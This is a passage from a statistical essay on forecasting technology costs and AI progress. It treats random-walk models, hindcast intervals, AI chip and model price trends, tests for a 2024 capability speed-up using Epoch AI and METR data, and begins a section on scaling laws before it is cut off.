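Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including crude oil, petrol, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by 0.13 a year on the log scale. They chose which technologies to drop using each one's full record, including the years their hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster partway through a record could not have known whether the technology would keep improving long enough to be included.

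A record in which early progress later stalled or reversed is more likely to fail the significance test. Excluding such records should make past trends look more reliable than they were. Long-horizon forecasts were too optimistic even with these records excluded, so including them might well have increased the over-optimism. The database also covers only technologies with a published cost record, which probably favours those that became important.

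The same problem applies to AI. Forecasters study AI prices because they have fallen so quickly, and a series chosen for its fast decline has probably had some favourable shocks. In a random walk, those shocks lower the price permanently but don't make further favourable shocks more likely.

### Other long-range hindcasts

An earlier paper, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), compared six formulas for fixed trend lines on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. The formulas included a generalized Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which costs fall as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units made so far.

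Wright's law did best, but only slightly better than Moore's. Production of most of the technologies grew exponentially, and when that happens the two laws give almost the same forecasts. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A sixth formula, which combined time and production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

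They considered starting each forecast from the latest cost, as a random walk requires, but kept the trend line because earlier researchers had used it and because its errors were more stable. Solar costs had recently risen above the trend, so their solar forecast drops sharply in its first year to get back to the line. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk forecasts avoid this drop.

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025), by one of the two researchers, brings together a decade of work on time-series models of this kind. The group has since applied hindcasting to the spread of technologies as well as their cost. Even with a validated method, the 90% interval for the world's yearly solar output in 2050 in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, a factor of 16.

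Economists have tested long forecasts on much longer records. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used 136 series that each cover roughly 150 years. They built intervals meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time, then counted how often they did. The table shows the coverage for the median series:

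| Type of variable | Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates, exchange rates and investment ratios | Random walk | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Growth rates and equity returns | Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Growth rates and equity returns | Independent yearly values | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Growth rates and equity returns | Autocorrelated yearly values | 70% | 66% | 54% |

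For the first group, Lunsford and West judged the random walk reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. But coverage varied widely around the median, and at 25 years it was between 39% and 84% for the middle half of the series. They found no well-calibrated model for either group at 50 years, though each series was long enough for only about two non-overlapping forecasts of that length.

The first row covers variables with no steady trend, so it doesn't support Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs, which have a strong one. Their model, a random walk with drift in the logarithm of cost, is equivalent to independent yearly growth, shown in the third row. The third row's intervals were too narrow on average, but for series with little autocorrelation, such as growth in output per person, they did about as well at 10 years as those of the better models. Allowing for autocorrelation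 brought coverage close to 68% at 10 and 25 years. Farmer and Lafond needed the same correction for technology costs.

### AI chips: a worked interval

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing performance the average dollar of AI chip spending bought in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. A line fitted to these 12 points rises by 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. The interval comes from bootstrap resampling, which can badly understate the error if shocks are permanent.

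The error formula gives an alternative. Weighting each type of chip by spending gives 12 quarterly values and 11 changes. On the log scale, the changes average 0.085 a quarter, with a volatility of 0.096. That is growth of 40% a year, slower than Epoch AI's fitted line because the average depends only on the first and last quarters.

For a forecast three years ahead, τ is 12 quarters:

1. The central forecast is 12 × 0.085, or about 1.02 on the log scale. A dollar would buy 2.8 times as much performance.
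2. The variance factor is 12 + 12²/11, or 25.1. More than half of it comes from uncertainty about the drift.
3. The standard error is 0.096 × √25.1, or 0.48.
4. With 11 changes, the 90% multiplier from Student's t distribution is 1.81. The margin is 0.87 on the log scale, a factor of 2.4 in each direction.

The 90% interval therefore runs from 1.2 to 6.6 times the end-of-2025 performance per dollar. Compounding the two ends of Epoch AI's growth interval over three years gives only 2.5 to 4.6 times, because that interval covers uncertainty about the slope but leaves out future shocks.

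The quarterly changes are also strongly autocorrelated, with a correlation of about 0.6 between neighbours, because most of the growth came with a single new generation of chips. The last column of this table uses Farmer and Lafond's θ of 0.63, although they estimated it from yearly data:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 90% interval, independent shocks | 90% interval, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
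| 1 | 1.4× | 0.9× to 2.1× | 0.8× to 2.4× |
| 3 | 2.8× | 1.2× to 6.6× | 0.9× to 8.8× |
| 5 | 5.4× | 1.5× to 20× | 0.9× to 31× |

A fall in performance per dollar over five years seems unlikely on engineering grounds, since new chips are usually better value than old ones and buyers can choose between them. The interval includes a fall mainly because 12 quarters of data are too few to rule one out on their own.

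In other ways the interval may be too narrow. Epoch AI uses one price per chip for nearly every chip, so its series leaves out later discounts and price rises. The line fitted across older technologies would suggest a yearly volatility of about 0.28 for something improving at this rate, but the quarterly changes imply only 0.19 if they are independent. The three-year forecast also covers as long a period as the data behind it. Lunsford and West's 50-year forecasts used records of about the same length as the forecast period, and none of their models was well calibrated at that horizon.

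### The price of a fixed level of capability

Estimates of how fast the price of using AI models is falling vary much more. Epoch AI finds that the price of matching an earlier model's benchmark score fell by a median of 50× a year. *The Price of Progress* puts the decline at 5× to 10× a year for models that offered the best combinations of price and score.

The second study covers April 2024 to November 2025. Its largest dataset has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and its smallest has 21 prices for 19 models on a software engineering test. Both have far more points than Epoch AI's series, which have four to nine each. But all the prices fall within about 19 months, so if shocks are permanent, the extra models add little information about the drift.

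*The Price of Progress* gives three reasons for its lower figure. It measures the cost of running a whole benchmark, which counts the extra tokens that newer models use; it leaves out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast; and it includes more models. The second reason fits poorly with Epoch AI's results, because its median decline rose from 50× to 200× a year when it dropped data from before 2024. The first reason probably explains only part of the gap, since Epoch AI found broadly similar declines in the cost of whole evaluations, though it excluded reasoning models.

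Selection may explain some of the rest. Epoch AI kept a series only if it contained at least four successive record-low prices, and a performance level whose price fell slowly is less likely to produce four in a short time. Each series also starts with the first model to reach its performance level, often an expensive frontier model, so part of the measured decline may be a single drop from that model's launch price to the price of a smaller copy. The 21 series share just 36 distinct price observations, so they amount to far fewer than 21 independent measurements.

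Even the longest of these series, the price of matching GPT-3 on the MMLU exam, gives an uncertain forecast. The price fell by an average of 2.35 a year on the log scale, or about 10.5×. Its volatility is about 0.85, after allowing for the uneven gaps between the nine data points. The error formula then gives a 90% interval for the next year's decline from 1.6× to nearly 70×. This interval assumes constant drift, although the price fell by about 17× a year until December 2023 and only 3.5× a year after that. The shocks are also not normally distributed, because a series of record lows cannot rise.

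Other ways of defining the price give much slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one. For the most expensive models, the fitted trend accounted for only 3% of the variation. But the tiers are defined by price, so a model that becomes cheap enough moves into a lower tier, which limits how far prices within a tier can appear to fall. The models in each tier also get better over time.

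Du reports a structural break in May 2024, with 16 observations before it and 44 after, an F of 5.74 and a p-value of 0.005. That p-value doesn't account for Du's search for the date with the largest F. Andrews's 5% threshold for such a search, with two coefficients, is 5.86, slightly above Du's F. Price competition may well have increased in 2024, but this test is weak evidence of a lasting change in the trend.

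### Beyond the range of older technologies

The fastest decline among the 53 technologies was for DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by 0.84 a year on the log scale, or about 2.3×. Chip performance per dollar is well within the historical range, and close to computer memory (0.45) and transistors (0.50). Most estimates for fixed capability are far outside it:

| Series | Data | Yearly improvement | Log scale | Within the range of the 53? |
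|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar, Epoch AI | 12 quarters, 2023 to 2025 | 1.49× | 0.40 | Yes |
| Cheapest tier of models, Du | 62 prices across three tiers, 2020 to 2026 | 1.9× | 0.63 | Yes |
| Fixed benchmark performance, *The Price of Progress* | 21 to 138 prices per benchmark, 2024 to 2025 | 5× to 10× | 1.6 to 2.3 | No |
| Matching an earlier model, Epoch AI | 4 to 9 prices per series, 2021 to 2025 | 9× to 900× | 2.2 to 6.8 | No |

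Competition and cheaper hardware do not explain all of this decline. *The Price of Progress* still found a drop of about 3× a year after removing the gains from better chips and counting only open-weight models, which leave less room for high profit margins because anyone can run them. That rate is 1.1 on the log scale, faster than for DNA sequencing. However, the rate varies with the level of performance. Prices fell by 31× a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but by only 1.7× a year in the lowest, and the lower rate is within the historical range.

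A forecaster who estimates the volatility of AI prices from older technologies has to extend the relationship between rate of decline and volatility beyond the data. Farmer and Lafond fitted both a straight line and a power law to that relationship. For a technology falling by 2.35 a year, the line gives a volatility of 1.8 and the power law gives 0.94. The GPT-3 price series is closer to the power law, but one series with nine points cannot show which is right for AI prices in general. The longest horizon over which forecast errors have been tested for the older technologies is also of little help if AI prices fall as far in three years as those technologies did in decades.

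The price of a fixed capability is also a poor guide to the cost of using the best model available. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running frontier models on its benchmarks rose by 3× to 18× a year, because the models became larger and used more tokens to reason. A forecast of falling costs therefore suits someone budgeting for the same task next year, but someone who always wants the best model needs a forecast of rising costs.

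### Training costs

No comparable series exists for the cost of training a model. Du gives figures of $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released about two months earlier. A trend line through one of these points would miss the other by a factor of 63. Du also related training cost to the price of using a model, but had cost figures for only 18 models, which came from many developers and served very different purposes.

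Dividing the growth in training compute by the improvement in chip performance per dollar gives an indirect estimate of how fast hardware costs grow. If compute grows 5× a year and a dollar buys 1.49× as much performance each year, the hardware cost of the largest training runs rises by about 3.4× a year. This estimate is rough because developers keep using old chips and also pay for staff, electricity and failed experiments.

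The uncertainties combine in the same way. With the yearly volatility of 0.5 assumed earlier for compute and 0.19 for chips, the volatility of training cost would be about 0.53 if the two were independent, and nearly all of it would come from compute. But if developers respond to better chips by training larger models on the same budget, shocks to the two series partly cancel, and training cost is easier to predict than compute.

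## Did AI capabilities speed up in 2024?

AI capabilities probably did improve faster after mid-2024, but the trend lines alone are weak evidence of it. In the best-known estimate, the pace of progress nearly doubled. If shocks to capability are permanent, a change of that size could easily appear by chance even if the underlying growth rate stayed the same. The case for a lasting change therefore depends heavily on other information, such as the new training methods developers adopted that year.

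### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a break in the running record of its capability index, the ECI. That record consists of 17 models, from DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 (104.0 points) to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 (154.0 points). Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at one date. It tried 5,000 dates, leaving out those near either end, and kept the date whose fit had the smallest sum of squared residuals (SSR).

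| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |
| Growth before, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85× | 1.3× to 3.1× |

The intervals come from resampling the models and refitting the lines. The interval for the speed-up lies entirely above 1, but the interval for the date spans 17 months.

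Epoch AI also compared the bent line with a single straight line using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which resembles the BIC but adds two points for each extra parameter regardless of the length of the series. Adding the bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converted these differences into an evidence ratio of 13.5 and a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the break. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets and the lower BIC in about 80%.

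These figures are enough to work out an F statistic, which Epoch AI did not report. For a least-squares fit with p parameters and T observations, leaving out constants:

AIC = T ln(SSR/T) + 2p

The straight line has two parameters and the bent line has four, counting the date. Subtracting 2p leaves 44.8 and 35.6, so with 17 observations the ratio of the two SSRs is:

e^((44.8 − 35.6)/17) = 1.72

The bent line has one extra slope, and subtracting its four parameters from the number of observations leaves 13. F is therefore about (1.72 − 1) × 13, or 9.3.

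An analyst who had chosen April 2024 in advance would need an F of only 4.67 for significance at the 5% level. For a search that leaves out 10% of the data at each end, as Epoch AI's did, the large-sample sup-F threshold is between 8.68 and 9.63, so the result is close to the threshold. That range does not strictly apply to trend lines. The right threshold is probably somewhat lower for two lines that have to meet, because neighbouring break dates then give almost the same fit, which leaves the search fewer distinct fits to choose from. If shocks are independent, the bend is fairly good evidence of a change.

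If random deviations from the trend accumulate over time, a bent line's better fit is not strong evidence of a speedup, because a bent line also fits a random walk with constant drift better than a straight line does. For a walk of T steps, each with variance σ², putting a bend at the midpoint reduces the expected sum of squared residuals from about σ²T²/15 to about σ²T²/24, a factor of 1.6, even without searching for the best date. Epoch AI did search for the best date, and its ratio of 1.72 is close to what a random walk would typically produce.

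Ho and colleagues found almost the same break with an earlier version of the index. On their scale, growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024, a factor of 1.95. That was just below the factor of 2 they required to count an acceleration as detected. A detection would have been modest evidence anyway, because the method has a false alarm rate of 38%. Even if it never missed a real doubling, a detection would raise the probability of one from 50% to only about 72%. The false alarm rate comes from simulations of progress along a straight line, and would probably be higher on a random walk.

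### Uneven growth before the break

A slope of 8.3 points a year suggests steady progress until April 2024, but the scores show nothing of the kind:

| Period | First and last record | Rise in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2022 | Gopher to GPT-3.5 | 14.6 | 55 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 7.2 | 7 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 1.5 | 1.4 |
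| April 2024 to November 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7 | 17 |

The break comes at the end of a year in which the record barely improved. This could be slow growth followed by fast growth, or a single growth rate interrupted by a long pause. A pause would not imply a lasting change in the pace of progress.

Measurement error may also explain part of the pause. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.8, but its interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7, and the version released three months later scores 121.9. If the first score is a few points too high, the real frontier rose more slowly up to March 2023 and faster over the following year.

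The earliest scores are the least certain. Epoch AI relaxed its usual rules to include models from before 2023. It accepted some with results on only three benchmarks, though every model on the frontier had at least four. The interval for Gopher's score is 27 points wide, compared with 7 for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI advises caution with the early scores but says its conclusions do not change substantially without the pre-2023 models.

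### The same scores as a random walk

Epoch AI has not fitted a random walk to its record, so the estimates below are a new calculation from its published scores. The gaps between records are uneven, so the calculation takes the length of each gap into account. Over Δ years, a random walk with drift b and volatility σ changes by bΔ on average, with variance σ²Δ.

The record rose 49.96 points in 3.95 years, which gives a drift of 12.7 points a year. To estimate the volatility, we square each change's deviation from bΔ, divide by Δ, add up the results for all 16 changes and divide by 15. The square root is 14.4 points per square-root year, so one year's growth would typically differ from the drift by 14 points.

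Splitting the record at GPT-4 Turbo, released the day after Epoch AI's break date, gives a drift of 9.9 points a year before and 16.6 after. The standard error of the difference is:

14.4 × √(1/2.34 + 1/1.61) = 14.8

Here 2.34 and 1.61 are the lengths of the two periods in years. The change of 6.7 points is less than half its standard error. The 95% interval for the overall drift runs from −3 to 28 points a year, which includes zero. AI has clearly improved since 2021, so something is wrong with this model.

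Three changes that together cover 23 days account for 78% of the variance estimate. The record rose 5.0 points in the five days between Gopher and Google's GLaM, 4.0 points in the 11 days between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.7 points in the seven days between Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Dividing by such short gaps makes these changes very large, and the first alone accounts for more than half of the estimate.

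Real shocks to capability do not arrive within days. Gopher and the Google model that followed it five days later came out of separate projects that had each taken months, and the difference between their scores reflects differences between the projects and errors in the index. In a random walk without noise, the whole difference counts as five days of progress, which makes the frontier look far more volatile than it is. Leaving out Gopher alone cuts the estimated volatility from 14.4 to 10.1.

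### Allowing for noise in the scores

A better model adds an independent error, with standard deviation s, to each score. Fitting both σ and s by maximum likelihood, adjusted for the estimated drift, gives very different results:

| Model | Drift | Volatility | Error in each score | Change of drift in April 2024 | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 12.7 | 14.4 | 0 | 6.7 | 14.8 |
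| Random walk without Gopher | 11.4 | 10.1 | 0 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| Random walk with noise | 11.7 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 6.7 |

Adding the noise term improves the fit considerably, raising the log-likelihood by about 5 for one extra parameter. An error of 2 points also seems reasonable for recent AI models, as it matches the width of Gemini 3 Pro's interval. The standard error of the drift falls from 7.3 to 3.2 points a year, so it is now clear that capabilities rose.

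The change of slope is now slightly larger than its standard error, which is still weak evidence, particularly since the date of the change came from a search. With so few points, σ and s are hard to separate. A volatility of 4.5 and an error of 2.6 fit almost as well, and would make the change 1.4 standard errors.

On the AIC, the bent line still does best. It scores 43.6, compared with about 46.7 for the random walk with noise and 48.8 for the straight line. But the AIC penalizes extra parameters too lightly when there are only 17 observations. With the usual small-sample correction, the bent line's lead over the random walk shrinks from 3 points to about 1, which is very weak evidence in its favor.

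The next seven months of data did little to show which of the two models fits better. Starting from 154 points in November 2025, the random walk's drift predicts a record of about 161 by mid-June 2026, and the faster slope predicts about 163. The actual record by June was about 162. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI rebuilt the index in between, and the gap between the forecasts is no larger than the error in a single score.

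The difference matters more over longer periods. Three years after Gemini 3 Pro, the faster slope gives about 200 points and the random walk about 189. However, the random walk's 95% interval runs from roughly 158 to 220, which includes both the faster slope's forecast and the 179 points that would follow from a return to 8.3 points a year.

### Eight curves, and a ninth

Comparing forecasts with outcomes avoids some of these problems, because a curve that merely fits noise in past data should predict badly. Epoch AI made this comparison in April 2026 with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks).

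The method is called expanding-window cross-validation:

1. Take only the data up to an early date, such as June 2024 for the ECI.
2. Fit each of the eight candidate curves to those data.
3. Compare the curves' predictions with later results, mainly those from the next six months.
4. Add one more observation to the data and repeat.

For the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The main conclusions stayed the same when it repeated the test with three other ways of preparing the data. One of these filled in a value for every day, so that a period with many releases would not look like a period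 of faster progress.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. This may be partly because the benchmark has only a short record from before reasoning models. It may also be because WeirdML gives a model just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on those conditions.

This is better evidence than a close fit to past data, but all eight curves are fixed functions of time. If random drift has recently raised the series permanently, a straight line fitted to its whole history will keep predicting values that are too low. A curve that bends upwards, or a new line that starts with the reasoning models, can sit closer to the latest scores and may predict better for that reason alone, even if the growth rate has not changed. The choice of curves also reflects hindsight, since nobody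 fitting curves in June 2024 would have included a separate line for reasoning models.

The obvious ninth candidate is a random walk with constant drift, which starts from the latest record and adds the average growth so far. A new calculation tests this method on the 17 ECI records. It uses the data up to May 2024 to predict every new record in the following six months, then repeats this after each later record, for a total of 18 forecasts.

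| Method | Typical forecast error, in points |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | 4.6 |
| Random walk with constant drift | 1.7 |

The random walk includes no acceleration, yet its error is far smaller than the straight line's. Its forecasts were too low by only 0.2 points on average, and leaving out Gopher raises its typical error only to 1.8. Many of the 18 forecasts overlap, and all of them use scores that Epoch AI calculated later with more data. Even so, the difference in error is large enough to show that beating a straight line is not, by itself, a sign of faster growth.

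The comparison does not rule out a speed-up either. A forecast that starts from the latest record is hard to improve on over a few months, whether or not growth has changed. To show a change, Epoch AI's upward-bending curves would have to forecast more accurately than the random walk, preferably over a year or more.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the second main source of evidence. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it compared how quickly horizons had doubled on the old and new tasks, depending on where the fit started. Its intervals are in brackets:

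| Models included | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growth of 3.6× a year, while 89 days means about 17×. The later the fit starts, the faster the growth appears. But the same recent models appear in every row, so the rows are not independent evidence.

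The choice of tasks affects the doubling time about as much as the choice of starting date. On the old tasks, starting in 2023 instead of 2019 shortened the doubling time by 31 days. Switching to the new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by another 34 days, although the two sets of models also differ slightly. The revision cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Both changes made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

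The random-walk calculation gives a similar result. On the old tasks, the record horizon grew 3.8× a year from GPT-2 in November 2019 to GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, then 5.6× a year to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If we count two records set five days apart as one, the volatility is about 0.46 on the log scale, and the increase in the growth rate is just under one standard error.

The revised horizons give growth rates of 3.1× and 8.9× a year, a much larger change, but the series is also more volatile. Based on eight of its records, including the old values for GPT-2 and GPT-3, the change is about 1.5 standard errors. This is stronger evidence for a speed-up than the old tasks gave, but it is still not conclusive.

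Data added since then have barely changed the trend. Old/New, a site by Dror Poleg, lists METR's fitted doubling times up to April 2026 as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

An early 2026 Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results shows that the data reveal little about the shape of the trend. It estimated model ability and task difficulty together, and tried four paths for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law, and a curve that levels off. All four predicted task success about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly, and the levelling curve almost never reached a horizon of one month. Adding models from before 2023 made a kink visible, but the four paths still fitted about equally well. A follow-up added a line with a bend in early 2024. It gave this line 64% of the weight against a straight one, and described the result as a lean rather than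 a clear win.

### A forecast that progress outpaced

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the record time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over 40. The record then was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

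Her original forecast was close to the long-run trend. From five hours in late November 2025, the three doubling times on METR's revised tasks lead to very different horizons by the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days, the trend since 2019 | About 20 hours |
| 131 days, the trend since 2023 | About 40 hours |
| 89 days, the trend since 2024 | About 115 hours |

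Cotra's first forecast is slightly above the first row and her second is close to the last row. The width of her original range was reasonable, because a random walk with a volatility of 0.5 would give a 60% interval with almost the same ratio between its ends. Her revision therefore came mainly from choosing a different trend.

One new estimate is weak evidence for such a large revision. At the long-run average rate, the horizon should have grown by about a third in the ten weeks between the two models, but it grew by a factor of 2.5. For a random walk with a volatility of 0.5 and no measurement error, the excess growth is nearly three standard deviations. If each horizon also has an error of 0.35 on the log scale, the excess is only 1.1 standard deviations. The actual error for Claude Opus 4.6 was probably larger, given how wide METR's interval was. Cotra also relied on other evidence.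 Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and AI agents had completed some precisely specified projects that would take people weeks.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

### Why the speed-up may still be real

A statistical test uses only the numbers in the series, but there was also an independent reason to expect faster progress in 2024. That year, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning and to release models that reason before they answer. Such methods can raise the growth rate for as long as developers keep scaling them up.

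The timing fits reasonably well. The first reasoning models came out five months after the estimated break in the ECI. Epoch AI dates a similar break in METR's time horizons to October 2024, with growth about 40% faster afterwards. Some models without visible reasoning were already above the old trend by mid-2024, which would make sense if developers had started using more reinforcement learning before they released reasoning models.

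The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up. This pattern also supports reinforcement learning as the cause, but it suggests that the speed-up may have been narrower than a rise in a general index implies.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes, argued after METR's assessment of Anthropic that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI alone. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast and soon dominated the record, while Anthropic's showed no such change that year. OpenAI also released the first reasoning models, so we would expect this pattern if the new method caused the acceleration. But splitting the data by developer leaves even fewer points for each trend.

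How much the statistics add to such arguments depends on the model of shocks. Suppose an analyst, given the new methods, puts the probability of a speed-up at 67%. Epoch AI's Bayes factor of 5.7, which assumes independent shocks, would raise it to 92%. Under the random walk with noise, the estimated change of 7.2 points, with a standard error of 6.7, is about 1.8 times as likely if growth rose by 7 points a year as if it stayed the same. The probability would then rise to only 78%. Even that is slightly too high, because the break date came from the same data.

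A speed-up is the more likely explanation in both cases, but its size is very uncertain. With a standard error of 6.7, the data fit an increase in growth of anywhere from a few points a year to well over ten. A forecaster who treats 15.5 points a year as the new normal is relying on the upper part of a short, noisy record.

### A second speed-up at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment raises the same problem with a larger effect. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use.

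The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. If Anthropic's record is a random walk with the same volatility as the industry's, 6.3 points, the increase in the growth rate is about 1.7 standard errors. That is stronger than the evidence for 2024, but it would not pass a conventional significance test either. METR's 95% interval excludes steady growth, but an interval that assumed a random walk would be wider.

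A single jump could explain part of the increase. In 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models above Opus, its previous top line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in slope. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, since including them raised the estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

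The unreleased models add less information than their number suggests. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways and points out that two of these models share dates with public models and are probably different versions of them. The paired scores are 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay also finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matches the data well. Part of the gain would then be a permanent shock to the level, which would raise every later value without speeding up growth.

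Other developers' models show a smaller change, and including them reduced METR's estimate of the speed-up to 1.4×. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Low earlier scores could make Anthropic's progress look faster than it was if the error has since disappeared.

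The cause of the speedup matters more for forecasts than its exact size. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI helping with research, but calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI. In that case, each company would have doubled its pace once, at different times, and the industry's frontier would not have sped up fourfold.

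Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's explanation would require. Progress depends on computing power for training and experiments as well as on researchers' work. She estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI would have to make researchers roughly ten times as productive to double the overall pace of progress and sustain it. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, growth should keep accelerating, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

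If Anthropic is catching up with a method that OpenAI adopted earlier, its growth should stay near the new rate and then slow once the method has been scaled up. If AI research assistance is the main cause, the growth rate should keep rising, both at Anthropic and at any other developer whose models are as useful for research. Given the ECI's estimated volatility and noise, one more year of data would distinguish growth of 29 points from growth of 58 fairly clearly, but often not from growth of 35.

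## What drift and breaks mean for extrapolating scaling laws

Forecasters can also use a scaling law to predict AI progress from training compute, one of its causes. Developers can test such a law by experiment instead of waiting for new records. But to forecast progress for a particular date, forecasters still have to project training compute to that date, and the compute trend can drift or break.

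### The formula and its origin

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. Their loss measures how badly they do this, so lower is better. The usual scaling law is:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and E is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows without limit. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss, which shrinks with more compute. Its logarithm is a linear function of ln C with slope −α.

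Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, trace this kind of formula back to work from 1994 on how test error falls with more training data. Jared Kaplan and his colleagues made it widely known with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They treated the number of parameters N (a model's adjustable values) and the number of training tokens D separately:

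L(N, D) = E + A₁/N^p + A₂/D^q

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its training data. The paper tested this with Chinchilla, a model trained with the same compute as the older Gopher but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If developers always split it optimally between size and data, both terms shrink at the same rate and the formula reduces to the first one, with α = pq/(p + q). *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted Hoffmann's law and estimated p at 0.348 and q at 0.366, which gives an α of about 0.18. The total loss falls more slowly because it includes a constant floor. With these coefficients, a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP has a loss of about 2.55,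 of which 1.82 is the floor, so at that scale the total falls only as fast as an exponent of 0.05 would imply.

### Why training runs escape the unit-root problem

Each run in a scaling experiment normally starts from new random weights, so an unusually high loss in one run does not make a high loss in the next more likely, and the experimenter can repeat the first run to check. Errors therefore do not accumulate as compute increases, as shocks do over time in a random walk. Twice as many runs provide about twice as much information, so ordinary standard errors and the bootstrap are reasonable tools.

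Runs can still share errors because they use the same data and method. Settings that suit small models may suit large ones less well, which gradually moves the losses away from the true curve. More runs with the same settings would not reveal the mistake. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) cites work that traced some disagreements between published scaling laws to such settings and to different ways of counting compute.

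### Errors in the fitted curve

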